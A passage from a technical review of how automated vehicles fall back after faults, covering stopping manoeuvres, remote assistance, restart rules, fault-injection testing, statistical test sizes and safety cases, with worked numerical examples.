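| 0.5 s | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| 1.0 s | 8.1 / 8.7 | 1.1 / 1.1 |
| 1.5 s | 27 / 47 | 6 / 7 |
| 2.0 s | 49 / 73 | 19 / 35 |
| 2.5 s | 65 / 86 | 37 / 83 |

These percentages are not crash rates for real traffic, because many of the scenes are consecutive moments from the same pair of vehicles and all of them include a following vehicle. The simulated drivers also can't swerve, and most never brake as hard as a real driver might just before a crash. About 10 per cent of scenes still ended in a collision in a further run that used the intelligent driver model with a one-second reaction time and both vehicles braking at 6.5 m/s². Brettin and colleagues claim only that such collisions are plausible enough to need a proper risk assessment, which seems fair.

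The benefit of gentler braking is easier to trust because it follows from simple mechanics. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h and the driver behind takes two seconds to react. If both brake at 3.41 m/s², the driver needs a gap of 28 metres to avoid a collision. If the vehicle in front brakes half as hard, 7 metres are enough. However, the vehicle in front then needs 56 metres to stop instead of 28, so it must be able to detect anything in its path twice as far ahead.

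A Level 4 vehicle with working rear sensors can consider traffic both ahead and behind when it brakes. It might brake gently if a lorry is close behind and the road ahead is clear, and harder if the road behind is empty. Ferreira and Fallahi cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that the timing of a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) and the way the vehicle stops affect safety after a fault.

Vehicles that can leave the lane must also choose when to brake. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) simulated a faulty vehicle that either began braking in its lane or waited until it had left the lane. The choice traded off how soon the vehicle stopped against how long the other vehicles needed to close the gap it left. Stopping time and distance depended mostly on how hard the vehicle could brake, because moving sideways took less time than braking. Braking in the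 lane also put greater sideways loads on the vehicle, which could be a problem if the fault had weakened its steering.

Steering can help in an emergency too. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 1,880 simulations of a T-junction with different speeds, levels of grip and times to collision. Evasive steering avoided 81 per cent of the collisions and reduced the average remaining impact speed to 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone. An impact at 9.0 km/h involves less than a quarter of the energy of one at 18.9 km/h.

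These results cover one type of junction, where stopping and steering were about equally difficult. They support preserving steering and side sensing after a fault, since a vehicle that can only brake cannot choose to steer instead.

### Does stopping minimise risk?

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Stopping Fails* that "stopping is not equivalent to safety" in complex situations where time is short. They point out that the argument for stopping, that a stationary vehicle cannot run into anyone, assumes that everyone else can adapt to a vehicle standing in the road. An ambulance crew may be unable to get past it, and drivers who swerve around it may meet oncoming traffic.

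Their evidence is a table of 11 reported incidents, mostly from news reports and public hearings. In some, vehicles blocked traffic lanes, emergency services or a ramp. But others did not involve stopping, such as one where a vehicle drove through an emergency scene, and one involved a delivery robot. A list of stops that went badly also cannot show how many went well. The incidents do show that a vehicle can avoid a collision and still cause serious harm.

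Tandon and colleagues want vehicles to interpret gestures and spoken instructions, recognise who has authority at the scene and accept remote guidance. This could prevent many unnecessary stops by vehicles that are working properly but can't interpret a police officer's instructions. It would help much less after a computer failure, because the software that interprets gestures may itself have failed.

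*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* goes further and warns that an MRM can itself be unsafe, because a vehicle has to assess its surroundings before it can minimise risk. Braking without this assessment may bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, but so may any other manoeuvre. The paper also cites a British guide to remote operation, BSI Flex 1886, which describes stopping in a straight line as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

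The paper raises a second difficulty, which occurs when an ADS requests remote help at roadworks because they are outside its ODD, and the radio link then fails. The ADS must then perform an MRM in conditions it was not designed for. The paper proposes allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still reach an adequate MRC without the link.

The same reasoning applies to weather. If a vehicle may drive until visibility falls to 150 metres, its MRM has to work in thicker fog than that, because the fog may keep thickening during the manoeuvre. If the MRM works down to 60 metres and reaching a refuge takes 30 seconds, the vehicle has enough margin only if visibility falls by no more than 3 metres a second. An ODD limit should therefore allow for the stop as well as for normal driving.

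There is still a good case for a simple, predictable stop, because it needs few working parts and engineers can test it more thoroughly than a manoeuvre across three lanes. Other drivers will probably understand a car slowing in its lane with its hazard lights on more easily than one drifting towards the kerb. Moving to the side can also be the wrong decision, as in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

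Ackermann (2023) developed Safe Halt, the emergency function described earlier, as a system separate from the ADS. The teleoperation paper also favours a dedicated system, whereas ISO 23793-1 treats the MRM as a function of the ADS. A working ADS has more information about the surroundings than a separate system and can usually find a better place to stop.

A vehicle can head for a refuge while keeping a simple in-lane stop ready, and switch to that stop if its condition gets worse. This seems better than relying on either alone, provided that the in-lane stop does not depend on the part that failed.

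Observers outside a vehicle may find it hard to tell why it has stopped in its path. According to the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), the ADS may have completed a fallback, or it may have lost even its backup power, leaving the rest of the vehicle to bring itself to a halt. Engineers need to know which happened to decide whether the vehicle needs better planning of where to stop or better redundancy against losing the ADS.

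On some roads, neither stopping nor driving on is acceptable. Kröger and Brettin suggest excluding such roads from the ODD even if the ADS can normally drive there. For example, a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h takes three minutes to cross a three-kilometre tunnel with no shoulder. If each vehicle has one serious fault per 1,000 hours and a fleet makes 1,000 crossings a day, a fault will occur in the tunnel about every 20 days.

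The operator could avoid the tunnel, or the manufacturer could ensure that the vehicle can reach the far end after any likely fault. The backup from the motorway example has only a 1 in 200,000 chance of failing during a full three-minute crossing. For this tunnel, being able to drive for three more minutes matters far more than being able to stop quickly.

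## What happens once the vehicle has stopped?

The minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) ends when the vehicle reaches a refuge or stops in its lane, but the vehicle still has to drive on or leave the road some other way. In the earlier motorway example, each minute in the lane added 100 collisions per million stops. If help takes an hour instead of 20 minutes, the total rises from 2,000 to 6,000.

### Passengers and emergency crews

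Passengers may be tempted to get out, which on a motorway can be more dangerous than staying in the car. Kröger and Brettin mention "smart" door locks as a possible improvement. These would have to open at once if the car caught fire, even without electricity.

Remote staff also need to know how the passengers are. According to Kröger and Brettin, the EU rules require a view of the vehicle's interior if a remote intervention operator is part of the safety concept. Robotaxi developer Motional told a US senator in 2026 that its remote agents have no access to interior cameras or sound, so they could not tell whether a passenger had collapsed. Even with a camera, it can be hard to tell whether a passenger has collapsed or is asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger in Los Angeles who fell asleep on the way home and woke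 to find firefighters opening the door.

A stopped vehicle may hinder emergency crews. Tandon and colleagues describe a driverless vehicle that stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an ambulance crew until first responders steered it out of the way by hand. They note that crews can override such a vehicle only by contacting remote staff or taking over manually, and both take time.

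Texas will require operators to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A useful plan would explain how emergency crews can move the vehicle when the radio link is down and nobody answers the phone. Moving it is fairly easy if it has a steering wheel that crews can unlock. Otherwise, they may need another way to release the brakes and push it.

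### Stay, rejoin traffic, limp or wait for a tow

Kröger and Brettin found that laws and standards give little guidance on how a vehicle should leave a minimal risk condition (MRC), and almost none on what to do if the fault remains. They suggest starting with a health check to establish whether the cause has gone and what the vehicle can still do. The vehicle can then stay where it is, return to traffic, "limp" slowly to a better place or wait for recovery. The best choice depends on where it stopped and why.

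| Stopping place | After a fault | After an ODD limit or unexpected event |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | Check whether it can limp to the shoulder | Check immediately whether it can drive on |
| Motorway shoulder | Return to traffic if possible; otherwise stay or limp to an exit | Return if the cause has gone and rejoining is safe enough; otherwise stay or limp to an exit |
| Lane on an urban or rural road | Move aside, unless moving adds to the risk | Move aside slowly, if driving outside the ODD is not too risky |
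| Beside an urban or rural road | Stay, and arrange a repair if needed | Stay until it is safe to return |

Even if a vehicle passes its health check, it may be safer for it to stay where it is. Suppose a car has stopped on a motorway shoulder because of heavy rain, and then the rain ends. To rejoin traffic at 100 km/h, the car has to accelerate from a standstill, which takes 11 seconds and 154 metres at 2.5 m/s². Kröger and Brettin accept that an operator might leave a healthy car on the shoulder because rejoining traffic is too dangerous.

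Limping has its own risks. The link to the operator may drop halfway, leaving the car in a worse place, or the fault may make the car swerve into the next lane. Other drivers who have got used to the car being stationary may also be confused when it starts to move.

### A power failure on the motorway

To explore such decisions, Kröger and Brettin developed "scenario trees" for five causes of a stop, including a failure of the internal power supply. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions whose answers lead to different outcomes. The simplified version below uses the options they discuss, but its figures are invented.

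A private car's main electrical supply fails, and the car stops in a motorway lane with 200 watt-hours left in its backup battery. The drive motor has its own supply. While the car waits, its computers, sensors and radio use 10 watt-hours a minute. A refuge is 500 metres ahead, and a recovery lorry is 30 minutes away.

1. Can the operator contact the car? If not, the operator calls the police and the recovery service.
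2. Has the main supply returned, and is it clear why it failed? If both are true, the car may be able to rejoin traffic. If the supply has returned for no known reason, the operator should assume that it will fail again.
3. Can the car steer, brake and sense its path on the backup? If not, it has to stay in the lane.
4. Is there enough energy to reach the refuge? At 30 km/h the drive takes a minute and uses about 33 watt-hours, so the car must set off within about 17 minutes of stopping.
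5. Is limping safer than waiting? Waiting 30 minutes for the lorry leads to 3,000 collisions per million stops. Limping is safer if fewer than three attempts in 1,000 end in a collision.
6. Has the car reached the refuge? It should then wait there for the lorry, because it has no other backup.

The answer to the fourth question changes while the operator is considering the others. If the operator is busy with other vehicles for 20 minutes, the car can no longer reach the refuge, even though nothing else has broken.

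In most of the cases that Kröger and Brettin examined, the vehicle could begin its MRM safely and reach an MRC. Many of the trees then led to a temporary return to the road, sometimes with a partly defective ADS, which places a heavy responsibility on the operator. In a few cases, the vehicle would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its design limits. This raises the question of whether someone outside the vehicle needs to monitor it continuously.

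They conclude that outside help, both remote and on site, appears indispensable, at least while automated vehicles are being introduced. The evidence is fairly thin, since the trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, include no probabilities, and cover only private cars. But the conclusion is modest and matches what companies do. Motional, for example, may send field staff when its remote agents cannot solve a problem.

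Kröger and Brettin call it paradoxical to rely on an operator to rescue a system that was meant to eliminate human error. After a long quiet period, the operator may suddenly have to understand an unfamiliar situation from incomplete data. Kröger and Brettin want the ADS eventually to manage without such help, but expect some uncertainty to remain.

### Advice, approval and remote driving

Remote staff can help a vehicle in three ways, which place very different demands on the person and the radio link.

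| Type of help | What the person does | Acceptable delay | Data and video | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Answers a question, such as whether a road is closed | Several seconds if the vehicle is stationary | A few images may be enough | One request at a time, from many vehicles |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes | Several seconds, if the ADS checks the path again before moving | Clear video of the path and nearby traffic | One vehicle until the decision, and preferably until the manoeuvre ends |
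| Remote driving | Steers, accelerates and brakes | A fraction of a second | Continuous video in all relevant directions | One vehicle all the time |

A one-megabyte photograph takes four seconds to send at 2 megabits a second, which is acceptable for remote advice but too slow for remote driving. If remote driving needs four video streams of 3 megabits a second each, one vehicle uses 12 megabits a second, and twenty vehicles on the same mobile mast would use 240.

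Most American companies say their remote staff only advise the vehicle or approve its proposals. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, says its staff cannot drive them remotely. May Mobility, which runs driverless passenger services, lets its agents suggest driving choices or approve those the vehicle proposes. Motional's agents can also suggest a different path, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. In each case, the ADS decides whether it can carry out the manoeuvre safely.

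Tesla is an exception. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on answers from seven companies, says that Tesla's staff can drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a vehicle covers 1.3 metres at 16 km/h, compared with 5 metres at 60 km/h. A low speed limit therefore reduces the danger from delay considerably, but driving that slowly would be dangerous on a motorway, where other traffic is much faster.

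The companies that disclosed an average one-way delay reported about 100 to 300 milliseconds. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. The senator's office worries that such delays could make advice dangerously out of date. For a stationary vehicle, however, the agent's thinking time probably matters more. If an agent takes ten seconds to study a scene, a car approaching at 50 km/h travels 139 metres. Cutting the network delay from 250 milliseconds to 150 shortens that distance by only 1.4 metres. The ADS has to check the road again immediately before it moves, however fast the link is.

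That check works better for obstacles than for traffic rules. The senator's report describes a Waymo vehicle that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Waymo says its ADS can reject a suggestion, but a vehicle often asks for help because it cannot interpret the scene, so it may have no good basis for rejecting a wrong answer. If a wrong answer could have serious consequences, it would be safer to ask a second person or stay stopped.

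### If the link drops

When a vehicle loses its link during remote driving, nobody is steering it until an onboard system takes over. That is why *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, as mentioned earlier, would allow remote operation only where the vehicle can stop safely without the link. The paper calls these conditions the "teleoperation ODD", which creates three zones:

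- Inside the ADS's own ODD, the ADS can drive and stop without help, so remote driving is possible but rarely necessary.
- Outside it, a person may drive or assist the vehicle remotely if an onboard system can still stop it safely.
- Where no onboard system can do so, remote operation is not allowed, even if the connection is excellent.

In the paper's example, an ADS can drive on an 80 km/h motorway in dry weather but not in rain. A remote driver can take over in the rain because a dedicated system can still bring the vehicle to an MRC if the link fails. Neither the ADS nor the remote driver can handle snow. The authorities might therefore permit the service in summer but not in winter.

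The proposal also applies to remote advice, even if the ADS always remains in control. Aurora says that if nobody answers a request, its lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. The senator's report objects that such assurances assume the vehicle can reach an MRC without guidance. With a teleoperation ODD, the manufacturer would have to demonstrate that it can.

The great advantage of the stopping system is that safety no longer depends on the mobile network, which the manufacturer does not control. A second network connection reduces dropouts but cannot rule them out. But the stopping system must work in conditions that the ADS cannot handle. According to the paper, this is difficult, and a vehicle with such a system is in fact a Level 4 vehicle.

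Stopping is easier than driving on. At 20 km/h, a vehicle needs only a few metres to stop, so in roadworks its stopping system has to interpret only a short stretch of road. Limiting the speed of remote driving could therefore extend the area in which it is allowed.

Other researchers cited in the paper propose a "free corridor", a stretch ahead that must stay clear so the vehicle can brake within it if the link fails. This protects against obstacles ahead but not against a lorry following closely behind.

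The paper mentions possible exceptions, such as driving a passenger away from imminent danger, but says they need further study. This caution seems right. It would be absurd to leave a car beside a wildfire because its stopping system was not designed for smoke, but a loosely worded exception could apply to almost any inconvenient stop.

### Who may restart the vehicle?

Under the EU regulation, the ADS's own checks can be enough to let a vehicle leave an MRC. According to Kröger and Brettin, ISO 23793-1:2024 always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes operation. A manufacturer can comply with both by always involving a person, but every restart then depends on someone being available.

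Self-checks are most convincing when the vehicle can directly measure the cause of the stop. For example, a car that stopped because visibility fell below 150 metres can confirm that visibility has risen to 300 metres. Self-checks are less convincing after a computer crash, because the restarted computer may pass every test even if a loose connector caused the crash and has not been fixed.

A remote operator may not find the connector either. Kröger and Brettin note that the vehicle is the operator's main source of data. A person is more likely to notice something the checks don't cover, such as a passenger standing behind the car or a police officer waving it away. The Hamburg project of Aslam and colleagues used the stricter approach. If the remote operator could not solve the problem, someone nearby, such as a delivery worker, had to help.

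The best rule for restarting probably depends on why the vehicle stopped. Requiring a person to approve the restart seems sensible after a crash or a brake fault, because a mistaken restart could be fatal and such events should be rare, but it is harder to justify after every rain shower. If a mobile network failure stopped hundreds of working vehicles, requiring approval every time could keep them all in place until the network recovered or staff reached them, unless passengers were allowed to give it.

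### One operator for 40 vehicles

Suppose one operator supports 40 vehicles. Each vehicle asks for help once every five hours on average, and each request takes about two minutes. The operator then receives eight requests an hour and is busy for 16 minutes of each hour. If the requests arrive independently and vary randomly in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 44 seconds. If 70 operators shared all the requests from a fleet of 2,800 vehicles, a vehicle would almost never have to wait.

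If a power cut or software error stops half the fleet at once, the 70 operators receive 1,400 requests, or 20 each. Answering them takes 40 minutes at two minutes per request, or about 46 if the operators also answer ordinary requests from the other half of the fleet. If each stopped vehicle needs five minutes because the situation is unfamiliar, the 20 requests alone take an hour and 40 minutes. Sharing the work no longer helps, because every operator is equally overloaded.

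Sharing operators between cities does help with a local event. If a power cut stops 200 vehicles in one city, 70 shared operators have about three requests each and can finish in roughly six minutes. Five operators assigned only to that city would need 80 minutes.

The ratio of one to 40 is close to one used in practice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* says that on 17 February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The agents respond to requests and do not continuously monitor the vehicles. This is efficient, but they may not notice a vehicle that is behaving wrongly if it has not sent a request.

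Of Waymo's remote assistance workers, only the US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The senator's report says that about half of the remote assistance workforce is overseas. If about half of those on duty are also overseas, at most about 35 people could move a stopped vehicle, or one for every 86 vehicles. The team also deals with emergency crews and the aftermath of collisions, so a widespread stoppage could increase all its work at once.

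None of the seven companies told the senator how often their vehicles need help, but Waymo's figures set an upper limit on the average staff time per ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week in total, and the company reported over 400,000 rides a week. Even if every agent were busy all the time, the average would be less than 1 minute 46 seconds per ride.

Response times are also missing. The senator asked how long a person takes to begin helping after a vehicle sends a request, but the published latency figures mostly describe network delay. A vehicle with a network delay of 150 milliseconds may still wait ten minutes for someone to become free. Motional measures how long its agents take to connect and to resolve a request, which is more useful, but its letter gives no figures.

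Working conditions affect how well operators handle a surge. May Mobility gives agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. These schedules don't show how quickly either company could bring in more people. To answer all 1,400 requests in the example within ten minutes, the operator would need 280 people instead of 70, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day.

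It may be better to reduce the number of individual decisions. Vehicles could restart on their own after stops with simple causes, or one operator could approve the same response for a group of vehicles with the same problem. Group approval is fast, but a single mistake would affect the whole group, so the operator would be wise to try the response on a few vehicles first.

The control centre should also handle requests for help by urgency rather than in order of arrival. A vehicle blocking a fire station needs help before one in a parking bay, even if the parked vehicle sent its request first. The control centre can sort requests by location, but a street that was quiet when the vehicle stopped may become an ambulance route ten minutes later. Emergency crews therefore need a direct line to someone who can give a vehicle's request priority.

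## How is a fallback tested and shown to be safe enough?

A fallback is hard to test because a vehicle rarely needs it. If a driverless taxi's main computer fails once in 10,000 hours and the taxi spends a tenth of its time in bends, the computer will fail in a bend once in 100,000 hours. Five prototypes, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years on average to produce one such failure.

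Engineers therefore cause the failure deliberately, a method called fault injection. Here, the taxi is driving at 60 km/h through the bend from the earlier steering example, which has a radius of 200 metres. When the main computer stops, the wheels straighten, and a backup computer must be steering within 0.8 seconds to keep the taxi in its lane.

### One failed computer, six kinds of test

| Method | How the computer fails | What the test can show | What it leaves open |
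|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault injection | A test program stops the main driving software | Whether the takeover logic works, in thousands of variations | Real delays and electrical faults |
| Hardware fault injection | Technicians cut the power or freeze a real computer on a test bench | How long the takeover really takes | How the tyres and the road respond |
| Simulation with traffic | Engineers switch off a simulated computer at chosen moments | How the outcome varies with speed, grip and other vehicles | Anything the model gets wrong |
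| Closed track | Technicians cut the power in a moving taxi | Whether a real taxi stays in its lane | Rare conditions and real drivers |
| Supervised road test | Usually it doesn't | False alarms and how well the backup reads real roads | The failure itself |
| Monitoring in service | It breaks by itself | What happens to real passengers in real traffic | Whether the first release was safe |

Software tests run the taxi's driving software on ordinary computers, connected to a simulated road. If the bend turns through 90 degrees, the taxi takes 19 seconds to drive round it, so engineers need 190 runs to test stopping the main computer at each tenth of a second. This is a good way to find awkward moments for a failure, such as when the main computer is halfway through sending the backup a new path.

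Hardware tests also show that a computer can fail in several ways. Cutting the power stops its heartbeat messages, and the alarm follows in about 0.15 seconds. But if the driving software freezes while a separate chip keeps sending the heartbeat, the alarm may never go off. The European Commission's 2022 text requires the approval authority to check how the ADS reacts to a fault in any individual unit. The check uses signals that imitate the effects of an internal failure, so it covers only the effects that the testers anticipated.

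Engineers should record how long each takeover takes as well as whether it passes. If the limit is 0.8 seconds, a backup could pass all 1,000 tests but have less than 0.05 seconds to spare in three of them.

Track tests add real tyres, steering and road. The Commission lets testers use soft dummies in place of other vehicles and modify the ADS for the test, as long as the changes do not affect the result. Testers can easily break that condition by accident. For example, a cable that powers the measuring equipment might also power a part that should have lost its supply.

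This test is hard to do on public roads because the Commission allows road tests only if they pose no risk to other road users. That nearly rules out switching off the computer in a bend with traffic around. Engineers can still run the backup in the background and check whether it would have planned a sensible path. If the safety driver takes over during a real fault, the engineers have to reconstruct what the taxi would have done alone.

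The Commission's minimum list of approval tests mentions minimal risk manoeuvres (MRMs) only for lane changes, so an authority that wants to test the loss of a computer has to rely on the general provisions about faults. The tests must also confirm that the vehicle does not block traffic by performing too many MRMs. This requirement is useful because a backup that takes over too readily could pass every fault-injection test and still obstruct other road users.

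### Three thousand runs without a failure

Suppose that the backup may fail to take over in at most one computer failure in 1,000. If its true failure chance is *p*, the chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, a backup that only just misses the requirement should have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives *n* = 2,995, or about 3,000 runs without a failure. A team that does 100 runs a day on a track would need a month. If the team had decided in advance to tolerate one failure, it would need about 4,740 runs. A good backup can also fail the test by bad luck. One that fails once in 10,000 attempts, ten times better than required, still has a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs.

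The runs also have to be independent and resemble the failures that will happen in service. Repeating an identical simulation 3,000 times produces the same result each time, and 3,000 runs on a dry track provide little evidence of how the fallback will perform in rain.

For a whole vehicle, this method requires an impractical amount of driving. To support the EU's suggested limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a death, which would take a thousand taxis more than eight years at ten hours a day. Aslam and colleagues cite an estimate that validating motorway driving may take 6.62 billion kilometres. The same thousand vehicles, each driving 300 kilometres a day, would need 60 years, and engineers would change the software many times during that period.

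Other evidence can reduce the number of runs needed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use conservative Bayesian inference. This method combines test results with what an assessor can justify believing beforehand, then draws the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with both. They apply it to a monitor that allows or overrides the main system's planned movement. In their example, the assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the monitor makes fewer than about one mistake in nine billion decisions.

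If an assessor had the same confidence in the taxi's backup, the formula would require only about 750 runs without a failure to support the limit of 1 in 1,000. After a single failure, the total would rise to about 28,000. The formula's pessimistic assessor allows that a good system might fail only once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so even one failure is strong evidence that the backup is not a good system. Most of the difference between 28,000 and the usual 4,740 comes from that assumption, and an assessor should be able to defend it.

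Salako and Muhammad also found that vague records can make a system look better than it is. A monitor can fail by missing a real danger or by raising a false alarm. Suppose the assessor has a lower limit only for the total failure rate. If the log shows which kind of failure occurred, no number of later successes can restore the lost confidence, because a good monitor might almost never fail in that way. If the log says only "one failure", a finite number of successes is enough. The assessor appears cautious in both cases, but the missing detail makes the second answer more optimistic.

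### From one bend to thousands of cases

The 3,000 runs cover one fault in one setting. The earlier example had 18 parts that can fail and 27 combinations of grip, visibility and traffic. With four kinds of stopping place as well, there are 18 × 27 × 4 = 1,944 cases. Testing each one 3,000 times would take 5.8 million runs. A track team doing 100 runs a day would need 160 years. A thousand computers, each simulating 30-second runs in real time, would finish in about two days. If engineers also included every pair of faults, the number of cases would grow almost tenfold.

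Nobody tests every case this thoroughly, so engineers have to argue that the chosen tests cover the rest. One way is to group faults by their effects. If a dead computer, a cut cable and a blown fuse all stop the steering commands at the same moment, one set of track tests may represent all three. Engineers have to confirm in the hardware tests that the effects are the same.

Engineers can also choose runs so that every *pair* of values occurs at least once, such as "computer failure" with "ice" and "ice" with "narrow shoulder". In this example, 72 runs are enough. However, the taxi might cope with any two of these conditions and still leave the road when all three occur together. Random sampling, which BMW's engineers used for blocked lanes, can find some of those combinations if the model includes them. Engineers should then add tests where a mistake would do the most harm, even if the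 combination is rare.

The European rules leave room for judgement in testing. The authority chooses combinations of test conditions that provide "sufficient test coverage", and the manufacturer has to demonstrate that the vehicle stays under control in untested conditions. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) gives voluntary guidance on scenario coverage, but none on the regulation's paragraphs about failures and minimal risk manoeuvres (MRMs).

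Drafting of the UN guidance has moved away from a numerical definition of sufficient testing. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed that "sufficient" should refer to the scope of the tests on the fallback response. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the total number, but removes references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. This is understandable because a parking robot and a motorway lorry need different tests. But a manufacturer could now justify 50 runs without stating how high a failure rate they could have missed. Fifty runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent.

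### Can engineers believe the simulation?

Simulation makes millions of test runs practical, but the results are useless if the simulated taxi behaves differently from the real one. The Commission's rules forbid approval based on simulation alone and require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible, which is assessed on five factors.

| Factor | What it means for the computer failure in a bend |
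|---|---|
| Management | The team can trace each result to the exact version of the model that produced it |
| Experience | The people who run the model know where it stops being valid |
| Description | The team states its assumptions, such as how quickly the wheels straighten |
| Data | The measurements behind the model cover the relevant speeds and road surfaces |
| Verification and validation | The software solves its equations correctly, and the results match real tests |

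If the backup takes over after 0.6 seconds, the earlier simplified formula for this bend predicts that the taxi will drift 0.48 metres out of its path, of the 0.85 metres available. If it drifts 0.55 metres on the track, the actual drift is about 15 per cent larger than predicted. The Commission expects manufacturers to allow for such uncertainty with a safety margin. If 15 per cent is the largest error they expect, they could count every simulated drift above 0.74 metres as a failure.

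A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect the drift most. If the backup takes control 10 milliseconds later, the taxi drifts less than 2 centimetres further. If a slippery road cuts the backup's available extra sideways acceleration from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s², the drift nearly doubles to 0.95 metres and the taxi leaves its lane. The team should therefore put more effort into measuring grip than into refining the computer's timing.

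A simulation model that matches test results on a dry track is not necessarily valid on ice. Under the Commission's rules, the credibility assessment determines the range of conditions in which manufacturers may use a simulation. A June 2026 proposal to amend the UN rules would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Connected Automated Driving reports that the UN rules also apply credibility requirements to track and road tests. That seems right, because a track with clean markings and no impatient drivers also simplifies real road conditions.

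An assumption that the simulation shares with the vehicle is the hardest part to check. If engineers use the same tyre model to design the backup and to simulate it, an error in that model could produce simulation results that match the design but not the vehicle's behaviour on the road. Only physical measurements can expose this. The authority may carry out its own physical tests, but it may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of the simulation team's expertise with its own, which is an odd restriction on an independent check.

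The details of virtual testing are still unsettled internationally. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN workshop on replacing some physical tests with virtual ones left open how to define levels of credibility and how to handle uncertainty and safety margins.

### What goes into a safety case

Engineers need a safety case as well as test results to explain why a vehicle is safe enough. The safety case connects the results to that conclusion through claims and arguments. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, breaking a main claim into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. The diagram also records the context in which the claims hold, such as the ODD.

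Three standards are particularly relevant:

- UL 4600, an American standard, provides criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, point out that it does not set out a process for constructing the argument.
- ISO/TS 5083:2025 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* lists it among the standards that use structured safety arguments, and links it to the principle of designing safety in from the beginning instead of relying on more testing at the end.
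- ISO/PAS 8800:2024 adapts the standards on faults and functional insufficiencies to artificial intelligence. It treats the safety argument as work that continues throughout the system's life, because changed operating conditions may make the argument invalid.

The last of these matters if the backup computer uses machine learning to find the lane. Fault injection can show that the backup takes over in 0.6 seconds, but not that it will recognise worn markings in low sun. The manufacturer also needs evidence that the training and test data represent such bends, and still do after the city repaints its roads.

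### An argument about single faults

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its taxi "reaches an acceptable stop after any single fault". It first has to define an acceptable stop, for example as one in the least dangerous place the taxi can reach with the equipment that still works, provided that the risk there stays below a stated limit. The claim also covers every single fault, so if a jammed steering rack would send the taxi off the road, the claim is false, however many other faults the taxi can handle. The manufacturer would then have to either redesign the steering, or exclude jams from the claim and argue separately that they are rare enough.

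With that exception, the argument might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The list of single faults is complete enough | Analysis from each part upwards and from each hazard downwards; repair records | An unlisted fault has effects similar to a listed one |
| The taxi detects each fault in time | Hardware fault injection, with measured times | Real faults behave like the injected ones |
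| The remaining equipment can complete the manoeuvre | Track tests and validated simulation | The backup works when the fault occurs |
| The taxi chooses an acceptable place | Simulated faults along the roads in the ODD | Traffic and recovery times match the data |
| All this remains true in service | Fault logs, stopping places and regular backup tests | The logs record failures as well as successes |

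For the computer failure in the bend, the second claim depends on a takeover within 0.8 seconds. The third claim requires track results showing that the taxi stays in its lane until it stops.

The strongest argument against relying on single-fault tests is that serious failures often involve more than one fault. In the earlier steering example, the backup was not working 0.5 per cent of the time because the vehicle checked it so rarely. The backup would therefore be unavailable in one computer failure in 200, five times the limit of 1 in 1,000, even if the vehicle had passed every single-fault test. The Commission's model form for approval results has a heading for tests "under single failure", so an authority could easily approve such a vehicle without noticing the problem.

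The manufacturer can answer part of this objection by testing the backup every morning. With ten hours of driving a day, a dead backup would then go unnoticed for five hours on average, and only about one computer failure in 20,000 would happen while the backup was dead. When one cause can stop both computers, the manufacturer should treat that cause as the single fault. A broken cooling pump that stops both therefore belongs on the list of faults the taxi has to cope with. Two unrelated faults can still occur within the same few seconds, but the manufacturer can estimate how often this happens and compare that rate with its risk limit.

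### Building the argument alongside the vehicle

Loba and colleagues derived ten requirements for the structure of a safety argument from published work and their own experience. Their team included people from the lorry maker MAN and the inspection company TÜV SÜD, and they worked on driverless lorries between hubs. The structure that they propose has these main parts:

- The product argument explains how the vehicle meets its risk limits, both in individual scenarios and over the whole fleet.
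- The process argument covers the organisation, its safety culture and its work after release. It includes compliance with laws and conformance with voluntary standards.
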